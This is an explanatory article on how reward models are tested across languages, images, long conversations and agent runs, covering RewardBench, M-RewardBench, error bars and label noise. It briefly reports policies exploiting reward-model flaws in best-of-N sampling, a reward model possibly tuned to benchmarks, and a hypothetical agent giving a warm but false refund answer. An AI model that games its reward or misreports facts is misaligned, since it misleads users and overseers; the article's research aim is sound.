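# How well reward models judge outside English single-turn chat: other languages, images, long conversations and agents

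## What reward models do and how they are tested

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or ranks the outputs of another AI system. Developers build reward models because much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a clear explanation or a sensible refusal, cannot be measured by a formula. They collect pairs of better and worse answers, train a model to tell the two apart, and then use its scores in place of human judgement. Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage in training assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

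Reward models make mistakes, and a system that trains on their scores learns from the wrong scores as readily as from the right ones. Developers therefore test reward models on answers whose quality they already know. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first public benchmark for this purpose, and it uses text answers to single prompts. Developers now also want reward models to judge answers in many languages, answers about images, long conversations, and agents, which are language models that carry out a task by calling software tools, browsing the web or operating a computer. A reward model that scores well on a test like *RewardBench* may or may not judge these well.

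### What the scores are for

In reinforcement learning, the model in training (the policy) receives a prompt and writes an answer. The reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Over many rounds, the policy shifts towards whatever scores well, including anything the reward model overrates.

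In best-of-N sampling, the language model draws N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The language model's parameters do not change. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that a larger N raises both the chance that the samples include a correct answer and the chance that one of them exploits a flaw in the reward model. They saw this kind of over-optimisation with many reward models on MBPP-Plus, a set of programming tasks.

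Developers also use reward models to filter training data by generating many outputs, keeping the high-scoring ones and training a model on those. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) cites Llama 2 and Llama 3 as examples. The equivalent for agents is rejection fine-tuning, in which developers train an agent on its own runs that a judge passed.

### Three kinds of reward model

A scalar reward model returns one number per output. To make one, a developer typically takes a language model, swaps its final layer for a layer that outputs a single number, and trains it on preference pairs. A preference pair is one prompt with two answers, one labelled better (chosen) and one worse (rejected). The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which turns two scores r into a probability:

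P(chosen beats rejected) = e^(r_chosen) / (e^(r_chosen) + e^(r_rejected))

Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs. For one pair this works out to:

loss = log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen))

If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the probability is 0.82 and the loss is log(1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.70. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A score of 2.0 therefore has no fixed meaning from one prompt to the next, and a scalar reward model that ranks answers well can still be a poor way to tell whether a single answer is good enough.

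An LLM judge is a language model, prompted or specially trained, that gives its verdict in text. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, calls these judges "generative reward models" and separates pointwise scoring (each answer rated alone) from pairwise scoring (two answers compared). The choice of method affects the result. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts on each judge, one asking for the best of four answers and one asking for a rating of each answer from 1 to 10, and reported whichever worked better. They found that judges tended to give several of the four answers the same rating.

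An implicit reward model is a language model whose probabilities are used to compute a reward, without a scoring layer or a written verdict. Direct preference optimization (DPO) produces such a model by training on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the trained model assigns to it divided by the probability that the model's starting version (the reference model) assigns to it. The answer with the higher reward wins. When Lambert and colleagues left out the reference model, average accuracy fell by between 4.5 and 18 points across 14 DPO models. When they used a similar but wrong reference model, accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing.

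Neither scalar models nor LLM judges are clearly better. In the 2024 RewardBench results, the best scalar model scored 89.0 and the best judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 88.1. On RewardBench 2 a year later, the best scalar model scored 84.1 and the best judge 82.1, and both were different from the top models in 2024.

### How to measure a reward model's accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model ranks the chosen output higher. A model that does so on 150 of 200 pairs has a pairwise accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

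Developers often need a verdict on a single agent run, with nothing to compare it with. A judge can then pass a failed run or reject a successful one, and these two errors can occur at different rates. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 runs, and the judge passes 50 runs, including 30 of the successes. The judge has passed 20 failed runs and rejected 10 successful ones.

- Precision is the share of passed runs that are truly successful. Here it is 30 out of 50, or 60%.
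- Recall is the share of truly successful runs that the judge passes. Here it is 30 out of 40, or 75%.

Precision usually matters more than recall when filtering training data, because every false pass adds a failed run to the training set as an example to copy. Low recall only discards good runs, though it can discard many of them.

Cohen's kappa measures how far a judge and the true labels agree beyond chance. It is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. In the example, the judge is right about 70 runs (30 correct passes and 40 correct fails). A judge that passed half the runs at random would be right about 50 on average, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. The correction matters when successes are rare or common. A judge that fails all 100 runs has a raw agreement of 0.60 but a kappa of zero.

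Reward models also differ in whether they judge the outcome of a task or the steps taken to reach it. An outcome reward depends on whether the whole task was achieved. For example, an agent told to move a meeting to Friday earns the reward if the calendar shows the meeting on Friday at the end. A process reward scores each step or sub-goal along the way. If the same agent first opened the wrong person's calendar and then corrected itself, opening the wrong calendar counts as a fault even though the outcome is right.

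These measures require only the reward model's scores or verdicts and trusted labels to compare them with. The tester does not need the model's weights, so Malik and colleagues could score closed models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 by prompting alone. Implicit reward models are harder to test because the tester needs answer probabilities from both the trained model and its reference model, which a service that returns only text does not supply.

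### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

RewardBench has four sections and 2,985 triples, each a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer. Lambert and colleagues took most of the material from existing test sets and checked it by hand. They threw out about 10% of the answers from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions.

Chat (358 triples) contains easy comparisons, such as an answer from GPT-4 Turbo against one from the far weaker Alpaca 7B. Chat Hard (456) consists mostly of hard negatives, rejected answers that look nearly as good as the chosen ones. Many of these are fluent replies to a question slightly different from the prompt. In Safety (740), the chosen answer to a dangerous request is a refusal. Safety also includes 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a novelist's question about how to describe an assassination, and for these the refusal is the rejected answer. Reasoning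 (1,431) includes 447 mathematics problems, and the rest of its triples pair correct programs with buggy ones in six programming languages. The two programs often differ by only one or two tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

The designers aimed for chosen answers of similar length to the rejected ones or shorter, so that a reward model couldn't score well just by preferring long answers. But the mathematics pairs in the Reasoning section set a human-written solution against a model's faulty one, and Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that the format of such pairs may contain spurious cues. A reward model could then pick the right answer by its style rather than its mathematics.

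The results suggest that a reward model's accuracy on one kind of chat may not carry over to another. Starling-RM-7B-alpha, a scalar reward model, ranked 98% of the Chat pairs correctly but about 46% of the Chat Hard pairs, which is worse than guessing. Both sections consist of short text exchanges, and the main difference is that the wrong answers in Chat Hard are more plausible.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts. About 70% of them are previously unreleased questions that people asked a chatbot, which lowers the risk that they were in a reward model's training data. Each prompt now comes with one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model gets credit only if it ranks the correct answer above all three, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

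Five of the six domains work this way. Factuality (475 prompts) contains answers with subtle errors, often deep in the text. Focus (495) contains answers that miss the question. Safety (450) and Math (183) resemble their predecessors. Precise Instruction Following (160) adds a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u", and a hand-written program labels each answer by checking whether it obeys the constraint (rule-based evaluation). Ties (102) has its own format and scoring because its questions have several right answers. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally and any non-colour well below both. A model does better on Ties when it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and when the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

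Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. One that Malik and colleagues trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 88.9 on RewardBench and 72.6 on RewardBench 2. Some of the drop comes from the format, because the model must score the correct answer above three wrong ones. The questions are also hard, and the best model in their 2025 results averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on Precise Instruction Following.

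Both benchmarks are proxies for the quality of the language model trained with the reward model. Frick and colleagues argue that this quality matters most, but measuring it takes a full training run. Among top reward models, they found that higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training.

### What the two benchmarks leave out

Neither benchmark reports accuracy by human language, and the sample items in both papers are in English. Lambert and colleagues tested six programming languages but did not vary the human language. M-RewardBench, a later multilingual set, reuses their prompts to fill that gap. One early benchmark, by Frick and colleagues, did include other languages. It uses 16,038 human preferences collected from a public chatbot site, and a little under half of the prompts are not in English.

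Images are missing from both as well. Malik and colleagues place RewardBench 2 among text-only benchmarks and leave pictures to separate test suites.

RewardBench's four main sections are all single-turn. They include 105 items from MT-Bench, whose questions have two turns, but Lambert and colleagues dropped the second turns. By the second turn, the two candidate models have already given different first answers, so the pair differs across the whole conversation and not just in the last reply. The only multi-turn data is in a supplementary section of older test sets, which includes 6,192 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and has half weight in the overall score. RewardBench 2 has no domain for conversations.

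Every item in both benchmarks is a request and some candidate replies. Neither benchmark includes an agent's trajectory, which is the full record of a run with its instruction, observations (such as search results), reasoning, actions (such as clicks) and results.

In a hypothetical case, a customer asks an airline's agent whether a ticket is refundable. The agent looks up the booking record, which lists the fare as non-refundable but changeable for a $75 fee. It then writes a warm, well-organised reply telling the customer that the ticket is fully refundable and that the money will arrive within seven days. The reply answers the question and gives a clear next step, and nothing in its text reveals the error. A second draft correctly explains that the fare is non-refundable and can be changed for $75, but this is less welcome to the customer. A reward model that receives only the customer's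 question and the two drafts cannot tell which is true, because the evidence is in the booking record.

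## How to tell a real drop in accuracy from a harder test

Newer test suites cover the languages, images and agent runs that RewardBench leaves out, and reward models often score lower on them. Suppose a judge scores 90% on an English chat suite and 65% on a suite of questions about images. The second figure is realistic, since *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports 65.4% for GPT-4o on 1,250 pairs of answers about images. The 25-point gap does not measure how much accuracy the judge loses on images, because the two suites ask different questions, and the wrong answers in one may be harder to spot. Their labels also come from different sources with different error rates, and guessing may score higher on one suite than on the other.

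A gap that large can appear even when a single model is tested only on English text. The reward model that Malik and colleagues trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 88.9% on RewardBench, 72.6% on RewardBench 2 and 70.1% on RM-Bench. On the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, it scored 64.6% where the answers have a checkable result and 63.2% where the labels are human preferences. Its highest and lowest scores are 25.7 points apart.

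### Matched and unmatched comparisons

To measure a real drop in accuracy, a tester has to use a matched comparison, which keeps the items fixed and changes one factor. If the prompts, answers and labels stay the same and only the language changes, a lower score is evidence that the reward model judges less accurately in that language.

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) is the main suite that allows a comparison of the same items in English and other languages. It translates RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate, so nearly every pair has an English original. Malik and colleagues list two English suites that also reuse RewardBench's prompts, RM-Bench, which varies the style and length of the answers, and reWordBench, which adds typos and paraphrases. MM-Eval, another multilingual suite, has no parallel versions of its items.

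Image suites are harder to match with text-only tests, because removing the picture usually removes the evidence needed to answer the question. VL-RewardBench draws on seven image datasets. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) takes some labels from expert votes and others from existing answer keys. *OSReward* (2026) collects recorded runs of agents operating a computer, and these runs have no chat equivalent.

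| Suite | Items | Matched comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| M-RewardBench | RewardBench pairs in 23 languages, plus a separate task of ranking translations | Yes for language, except in the separate task |
| RM-Bench, reWordBench | RewardBench prompts with altered style, length or wording | Yes, but only within English text |
| MM-Eval | Multilingual items without parallel versions | No |
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly new English prompts, usually with four answers | No |
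| VL-RewardBench | Pairs of answers about single images | No |
| Multimodal RewardBench | Pairs of answers about images | No |
| OSReward | Computer-use runs, each with a human verdict | No |

Even M-RewardBench does not exactly match the English RewardBench. Gureja and colleagues removed items that do not work in translation, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon". This cut the four categories taken from RewardBench from 2,985 pairs to 2,869, and Chat from 358 to 296. The team does not appear to say whether it also left these pairs out of the English scores. This could matter in Chat, where a model that ranks 340 of the 358 English pairs correctly (95.0%) could score anywhere from 93.9% to 100% on the remaining 296.

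Machine translation changes the quality of the writing as well as the language. Reward models scored 1 to 3 points lower when Gureja and colleagues used a weaker translator, NLLB 3.3B. A drop in accuracy on a machine-translated Hindi test therefore reflects both the reward model's weakness in Hindi and the translator's.

### A worked example

Suppose a reward model judges 1,000 pairs in English and then the same pairs in translation:

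| | Right in translation | Wrong in translation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 760 | 90 | 850 |
| Wrong in English | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 85% to 80%. A different sample of 1,000 pairs would have given a slightly different drop, and the standard error estimates how much such results vary from sample to sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing it from the item-by-item differences when two models answer the same questions. The same arithmetic works for one model on two versions of each item. Count −1 for each of the 90 pairs that flipped to wrong, +1 for each of the 40 that flipped to right, and 0 for the rest. The standard error is the standard deviation of these numbers divided by the square root of their count:

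√((0.13 − 0.05²) / 1,000) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the drop is between 2.8 and 7.2 points. A tester who ignores the pairing and treats the two scores as separate experiments gets a larger standard error:

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 points

Pairing helps because a pair that is hard in English tends to be hard in translation too, and subtraction cancels out this shared difficulty. Here both methods detect the drop. If 80 pairs had flipped to wrong and 50 to right, the drop would be 3 points. The paired interval would then run from 0.8 to 5.2 points, while the unpaired interval would run from −0.3 to 6.3, which includes the possibility that accuracy didn't fall. The paired calculation needs item-level results, so a reader who has only two published averages can calculate only the wider interval.

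The 5-point drop also doesn't show how many verdicts changed. The model changed its verdict on 130 pairs after translation, and Cohen's kappa between its English and translated verdicts is only 0.55. Gureja and colleagues report this agreement between verdicts for their models too, and it can be low even when average accuracy barely changes.

Some verdicts may switch for reasons unrelated to language. An LLM judge that samples its text at random can give two different verdicts on the same English pair. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model under unchanged conditions. The equivalent for a reward model is to run the English suite twice and count the switched verdicts before attributing any switches to translation.

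### Sampling error in a single score

The standard error of an accuracy score p on n independent items is √(p(1 − p)/n). Near 50% accuracy, the 95% margin for the 1,250 pairs of VL-RewardBench is about 2.8 points either way. The margin is much wider for its subgroups. Li and colleagues sort 895 of the pairs by type of error, including 69 on visual attributes, 60 on counting and 51 on miscellaneous errors. With 51 pairs the margin is about 14 points, so a score of 60% in that group is hard to tell from guessing. Halving a margin takes four times as many items. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new test, based on a calculation that about 969 are enough to detect a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time.

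The standard error formula assumes that items are independent, but translations of the same question are not. M-RewardBench has 66,787 instances, but nearly all of them are the same 2,869 pairs repeated in 23 languages. MGSM has 250 school math problems, each in ten languages. When Miller grouped the translations of each problem together, the standard error of the overall score rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

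Scoring each language separately avoids that problem but makes false alarms more likely. A tester who checks 23 languages for a drop and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each should expect about one false alarm even if the model is equally good in all of them. Holm's procedure, which the software library *evalci* (2026) applies, corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are many comparisons.

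### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a share e of the pairs have the chosen and rejected answers swapped, and the swaps are unrelated to the reward model's own mistakes. A model with true accuracy a then gets credit when it is right and the label is right, and also when both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a reward model with a true accuracy of 90% will measure at 82%, and one with a true accuracy of 65% will measure at 62%. The loss is e(2a − 1), where e is the share of wrong labels and a is the true accuracy, so it is largest for the best models and zero for a model that guesses at random. Wrong labels alone could lower a measured accuracy from 90% to 65% only if about 31% of the pairs were mislabeled.

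The error rates found so far are well below that. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) tested 114 models on seven benchmarks, including RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. They flagged the 874 of 19,164 items whose labels stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to reject. GPT-5.4, drawing on the judgements of several strong models, classed 81% of the flagged items and 3% of the others as mislabelled or subjective. Together, these rates suggest that between 6% and 7% of all the items are mislabelled or subjective.

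*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) suggests that RewardBench's own labels are more reliable. Doctoral students relabeled 50 items that the study's ten best models most often got wrong, where label errors should be most common. Their majority vote matched the original label 98% of the time. With only 50 items, the true error rate in that group could still be as high as one in ten. Land and Bikel's figure also pools seven benchmarks, so the two findings can both be right.

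Wrong labels do not always lower a score. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in Malik and colleagues' 2025 results, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they detected, compared with 38% for other reward models. They suggest that the model was trained on overlapping data or that its developers tuned it to the benchmarks, but they cannot tell which from their data. If 10% of labels are wrong, a model that is right on 90% of the correctly labeled items and agrees with 78% of the wrong labels would score 89%. It would score 82% if it were also right on 90% of the mislabeled items.

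Label errors are a greater worry in test suites built from items that models fail, because some of those apparent failures are correct answers marked wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds that selecting images this way raises the share of label errors in vision benchmarks. Li and colleagues chose about three quarters of VL-RewardBench from pairs that four small models misjudged, though they also checked those pairs by hand and kept only 932 of 3,785. Correcting labels can change which model looks best. When *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels of POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are not in a picture, models including InternVL2.5-8B fell to the bottom of the ranking. The corrections also left unequal numbers of yes and no answers, which may explain part of the change.

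Wrong labels can distort even a matched comparison. If the same 10% of labels are wrong in both languages, a true drop of 5 points shows up as 4. If translation makes some correct English labels wrong, measured accuracy can drop even when the judge is no worse. In Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish, native speakers disagreed with 2% to 6% of M-RewardBench's labels after Gureja and colleagues had filtered the items and corrected some labels. If all of those labels were wrong because of translation, a judge that is 85% accurate in English would seem to lose 1 to 4 points.

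### Scores with different chance levels

Guessing scores 50% on a pair and 25% when one answer in four is right, so 70% means something different in each format. One way to adjust for this is to subtract the chance score and divide by the gap between chance and a perfect score. For the reward model trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this turns 88.9% on RewardBench into 78% and 72.6% on RewardBench 2 into 63%. Guessing then scores zero on both benchmarks, but an adjusted score between zero and 100% on one is still not equivalent to the same score on the other.

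A model with 88.9% pairwise accuracy would beat all three wrong answers 0.889³ = 70% of the time if the three comparisons were independent. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because all three comparisons involve the same right answer. The four-answer format could therefore account for most or all of this model's fall to 72.6%. This is only a rough check, because the two suites also differ in their questions and one of RewardBench 2's six domains is scored differently. Where scores for all the answers are available, a cleaner method is to split each four-answer item into three pairs and compute pairwise accuracy.

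Measured accuracy also depends on how a test scores ties. When a judge rates all four answers to an item 7 out of 10, Malik and colleagues give it a quarter of a point in their rating-based tests, which is the average score for guessing. A test that counts ties as errors would give it zero.

Precision on agent runs can't be compared directly with pairwise accuracy, because precision has no fixed chance level. Precision is the share of the runs a judge passes that actually succeeded. A tester can compute it from human labels like those in OSReward, where three people label each run and two senior reviewers settle any disagreement. A judge that passes runs at random has a precision equal to the agent's success rate. Precision of 70% would therefore be useful with an agent that succeeds 40% of the time, but worse than guessing with one that succeeds 80% of the time. Pairwise accuracy of 70%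 is always 20 points better than guessing.

### The date of the model

GPT-4o scored 65.4% on VL-RewardBench in 2024, and every model that Li and colleagues tested dates from that year, so the score should not be quoted as the accuracy of reward models on images in 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% on RewardBench 2 in 2025, but comparing the two scores would add a generation of model development to all the other differences between the suites. Reports also need to give the exact model version, because companies update models without renaming them. Gureja and colleagues give theirs as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which lets a later tester check whether a new score comes from the same model. Once a suite is public, its items can enter the training data of newer models, so a higher score on an old suite may come from better judgement or from having seen the answers.

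## Judging answers in languages other than English

A reward model that judges well in English is usually less accurate when the same question and answers are in another language. Among models from 2024 or earlier, LLM judges lost about 3 points of accuracy on average, and scalar and implicit reward models lost more than 8. LLM judges from 2025 mostly lose 3 points or less on the same test. The test uses machine-translated English questions and measures only whether a reward model ranks two answers in the right order. It doesn't measure how well a model judges answers to questions that native speakers ask, or whether a score of 4 out of 5 means the same thing in Hindi as in French.

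### How M-RewardBench works

Gureja and colleagues had people check the machine translations of RewardBench, then removed items that did not work in other languages. These included items that depend on English itself and tasks about Excel functions or software documentation, which machine translation handles badly. For each language, they kept 296 pairs in Chat, 407 in Chat Hard, 736 in Safety and 1,430 in Reasoning. The results list only 22 languages, so the total of 23 seems to count Chinese twice, in simplified and traditional characters.

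Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish initially disagreed with 13% to 20% of the labels in a sample of pairs. Filtering and corrections brought disagreement down to between 2% and 6%. Most of the initial disagreements came from annotators who preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. Gureja and colleagues treated these as annotation errors, discussed them with the annotators and updated the labels. The lower figures partly reflect that discussion, so they are weaker evidence that the labels are correct than agreement from a new group of speakers would be.

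M-RewardBench also has a task with no English counterpart, in which the reward model picks the better of two translations. The translations come from MAPLE, a dataset in which human translators rated five translations of each source text from 1 to 6. An easy pair consists of the highest-rated and lowest-rated translations. A hard pair consists of two of the other three, with ratings that are close but at least half a point apart. There are 100 easy and 100 hard pairs for each of four directions: German to English, English to German, Chinese to English and English to Chinese.

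### How much accuracy falls in translation

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the English RewardBench to the average of its translated versions. It covers the ten models with the highest multilingual scores in the study by Gureja and colleagues.

| Model | Type | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | −1.6 | −3.6 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
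| GPT-4o | LLM judge | −2.8 | −6.0 | −4.2 | −2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | LLM judge | −0.6 | −6.5 | −4.8 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | LLM judge | −1.8 | −11.6 | −8.5 | −2.9 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | LLM judge | −1.8 | −2.4 | −3.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | LLM judge | −2.4 | −9.1 | +2.9 | −2.1 |
| Command R+ | LLM judge | −0.8 | −3.8 | −9.6 | −2.0 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | −20.8 | −8.0 | −3.4 | −6.6 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Scalar | −10.3 | −4.0 | −11.7 | −4.7 |
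| Tülu 2 13B DPO | Implicit | −20.4 | −2.3 | −11.5 | +1.0 |

Across all the models in the study, the worst LLM judge lost about 6 points overall, while the worst scalar and implicit models lost more than 13. The type of model matters most in Chat, where every judge in the table lost less than 3 points and the other three models lost between 10 and 21. But in Chat Hard, the LLM judge Llama 3.1 70B lost 11.6 points, more than any of the scalar or implicit models. A developer who picks an LLM judge because judges lose only 3 points on average could still get one that loses about four times as much on the harder comparisons.

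Averaged over the ten models, the loss is smallest in Reasoning, at about 2 points. Most of its pairs are computer programs, which look much the same whatever language the request is in, so this category probably tests models' grasp of the foreign language less than the others do.

The Chat losses are less certain than they appear in the table. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested the two scalar models again on 100 Chat pairs per language. URM ranked 97 of the English pairs correctly and an average of 85 in the other languages, a loss of 12 points compared with 21 in the table. BTRM lost less than 2 points, compared with 10 in the table. The smaller sample may contain easier pairs than the full category.

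Both studies found that URM is unusually weak in Hebrew. It ranked 56 of the 100 Hebrew Chat pairs correctly, which is hard to tell from guessing. Across all of M-RewardBench, it scored 64.0% in Hebrew, compared with its average of 76.2% and its best score of 79.8%, in Spanish.

Scalar models' accuracy varies much more from language to language than that of the best judges. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy ranged from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French. Tülu 2.5 13B RM, a scalar model, scored 75.2% in Portuguese but 56.3% in Hindi. Averaged over all 23 models in the full results, accuracy was about 64% in Persian and Hebrew, 65% in Hindi and Greek, and 70% in Portuguese, Spanish and French. A model's English score predicts its multilingual average well, with a correlation of 0.92, but it is a poor predictor of how a scalar model will do in a particular language.

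Gureja and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to compare each model's verdicts on translated items with its verdicts on the English versions, and found that no model was completely consistent. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate on average than Llama 3 70B (76.6% against 71.8%), but Llama 3 70B was more consistent across languages. On many Indonesian items, the six best judges' verdicts agreed with their English ones only weakly, or even less than chance would produce. Most of these items were in the Chat category. The judges were more consistent in Safety and Reasoning, where there is usually a clear right answer.

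Scalar models did much better at comparing translations than at judging the translated RewardBench questions. Eurus RM 7B, a scalar model, averaged 80.0% on the MAPLE translation pairs, close to GPT-4o's 82.5%, but scored 67.3% on the RewardBench questions, where GPT-4o scored 81.1%. Every MAPLE item contains some English, either in the source text or in the translations, which may help a model that is weak in the other language. Both types of model had difficulty with the hard pairs. GPT-4o chose correctly in 95% of the easy English-to-German pairs but in only 61% of the hard ones. With 100 pairs, that is barely distinguishable from guessing.

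### Scores of newer judges

The original study tested models from 2024 or earlier. *MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) and *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer LLM judges on RewardBench, M-RewardBench and MM-Eval, a separate multilingual benchmark (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024). The table gives accuracy in percent.

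| Judge | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.0 | 85.8 | 71.9 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.8 | 88.1 | 77.5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8 | 86.6 | 82.0 | Anugraha and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.3 | 89.1 | 85.0 | Anugraha and colleagues |
| RM-R1-32B | 90.9 | 88.0 | 80.6 | Anugraha and colleagues |
| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 89.6 | 89.0 | 76.3 | Anugraha and colleagues |

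These judges lose between 0.2 and 2.9 points when the English questions are translated, though differences of less than a point could be sampling error. GPT-4o scored 81.1% on M-RewardBench in the original study and 85.8% in this one. Differences in the model version, prompt or scoring could explain the gap, so it is safest to compare losses within a single study.

Neither paper tested a scalar or implicit reward model from 2025, so the smaller losses are evidence only about LLM judges. A developer who trains with a scalar model cannot assume that it has improved in the same way.

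### What translated questions leave out

M-RewardBench uses prompts translated from English, so its Hindi section tests whether a reward model can judge answers to questions an American or British user might ask. Few of these resemble the questions a Hindi speaker in Lucknow might ask about a local exam, a recipe or a family ceremony. Gureja and colleagues note that their benchmark does not explicitly test cultural preferences. They also removed questions about English rhymes and grammar without adding equivalent questions about the other languages.

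Translated test sets also lack many faults in phrasing. Hindi has several words for "you", and a customer service reply that addresses an elderly stranger as *tum* instead of the respectful *aap* would sound rude. English has only one "you", so the English answers in RewardBench can't contain this mistake, and translation can add it only by accident. Google Translate can also correct a clumsy sentence in the rejected answer or introduce an error into the chosen one, which would make the two answers harder to tell apart.

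MM-Eval covers 18 languages. It has no parallel English items, so it cannot measure how much accuracy judges lose outside English, but it can rank them. Its ranking differs considerably from M-RewardBench's. Nemotron-Multilingual-49B beats Qwen3-8B by 2.5 points on M-RewardBench and loses to it by 5.7 points on MM-Eval. The mix of tasks may explain some of this difference, but a developer who compared these two judges only on translated questions could still choose the wrong one for other multilingual work.

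Results on the Indonesian benchmark IndoPref raise a similar concern. Anugraha and colleagues found that judges with 88% to 89% on M-RewardBench scored only 68% to 74% on IndoPref. M-Prometheus-14B, a judge trained specifically for multilingual work, scored 79.5% on M-RewardBench and 48.2% on IndoPref, which is no better than guessing. Noisy preference labels may keep the best possible score on IndoPref well below 100%, but they would not explain why M-Prometheus-14B did so much worse than the other judges on the same labels.

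### A preference for machine-translated text

LLM judges may prefer text that reads like a machine translation over text that a person wrote. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Belebele, a reading comprehension dataset that covers 122 languages. They chose ten languages with plentiful training text, ten with a moderate amount and ten with little, and took 200 items from each. For every item, the judge compared a human-written text with a version of it machine-translated into another language and back. The judge saw each pair in both orders, to rule out a preference for whichever text came first.

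The measure of bias counts only the items on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders:

bias = items on which the judge chose the machine version both times / items with the same verdict both times

If a judge is consistent on 150 of 200 items and prefers the machine version on 45 of those 150, its bias is 0.30. A judge that always preferred the human text would score zero. GPT-4o showed little bias in languages with plentiful training text, but much more in languages where training text is scarce.

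Belebele has the same passages in every language, so most of its human-written text is translated from English. The results therefore compare human translation with machine translation and do not show how judges treat text originally written in those languages. Zhang and colleagues later repeated the test on two other datasets, Aya (open-ended instructions) and XL-Sum (news summaries), and found the bias there too.

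The researchers suggest two causes. A judge's internal representation of the machine version tends to be closer to its representation of English, and the machine version is easier for the judge to predict from an English translation. Both measures correlated with the judge's preferences. These correlations do not prove that either one causes the bias, and the researchers say too little is known about the models' training data to settle the question.

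The bias toward translated text should mostly cancel within M-RewardBench, because both answers in each pair went through the same translator. It matters more when the answers come from different sources. For example, a developer might collect some answers from Swahili writers, translate others from English, and use a judge to pick which ones to train on. A biased judge would tend to discard the writers' answers, and the chatbot could learn to write Swahili that sounds translated.

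### The same answer can get a higher score in another language

The tests so far compare two answers. Reward models also score single answers, and these scores can change with the language even when the content stays the same.

Zhou and colleagues measured this shift with the rejected answers from RewardBench and M-RewardBench. They used 100 answers from each of the four categories in English and 22 other languages. Four LLM judges rated every answer from 1 to 5, with instructions in the same language as the answer. Four scalar reward models scored the same answers without instructions.

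The judges gave the highest average rating in Hindi (3.71) and the lowest in Italian (3.20), with English at 3.25. Because the scalar models use different scales, the researchers converted their scores to standard deviations above or below each model's average. Greek scored highest (+0.54) and English lowest (−0.54). These models tended to give higher scores to languages with less text on the web (rank correlation −0.81). Exceptions included Indonesian, which scored almost as low as English.

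Multilingual training did not remove the shift in M-Prometheus-14B, which gave Chat answers an average of 3.75 in Hindi and 2.59 in Italian, a wider gap than the four judges showed together. Two judges from 2025 also showed the shift. Their average scores for the safety questions differed between languages by up to 0.63 points for GPT-4.1-mini and up to 1.28 for Qwen3-32B.

The benchmark's creators say that they produced the non-English items with Google Translate and human checks. Zhou and colleagues say that professional translators produced them all, but the creators' account should be the reliable one. Because the English answers are originals and all the others are machine translations, a judge's preference for translated text could raise every non-English score. It could raise scores more in languages with less training text, where Zhang and colleagues found the strongest bias. The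 study cannot separate this effect from the effect of language itself.

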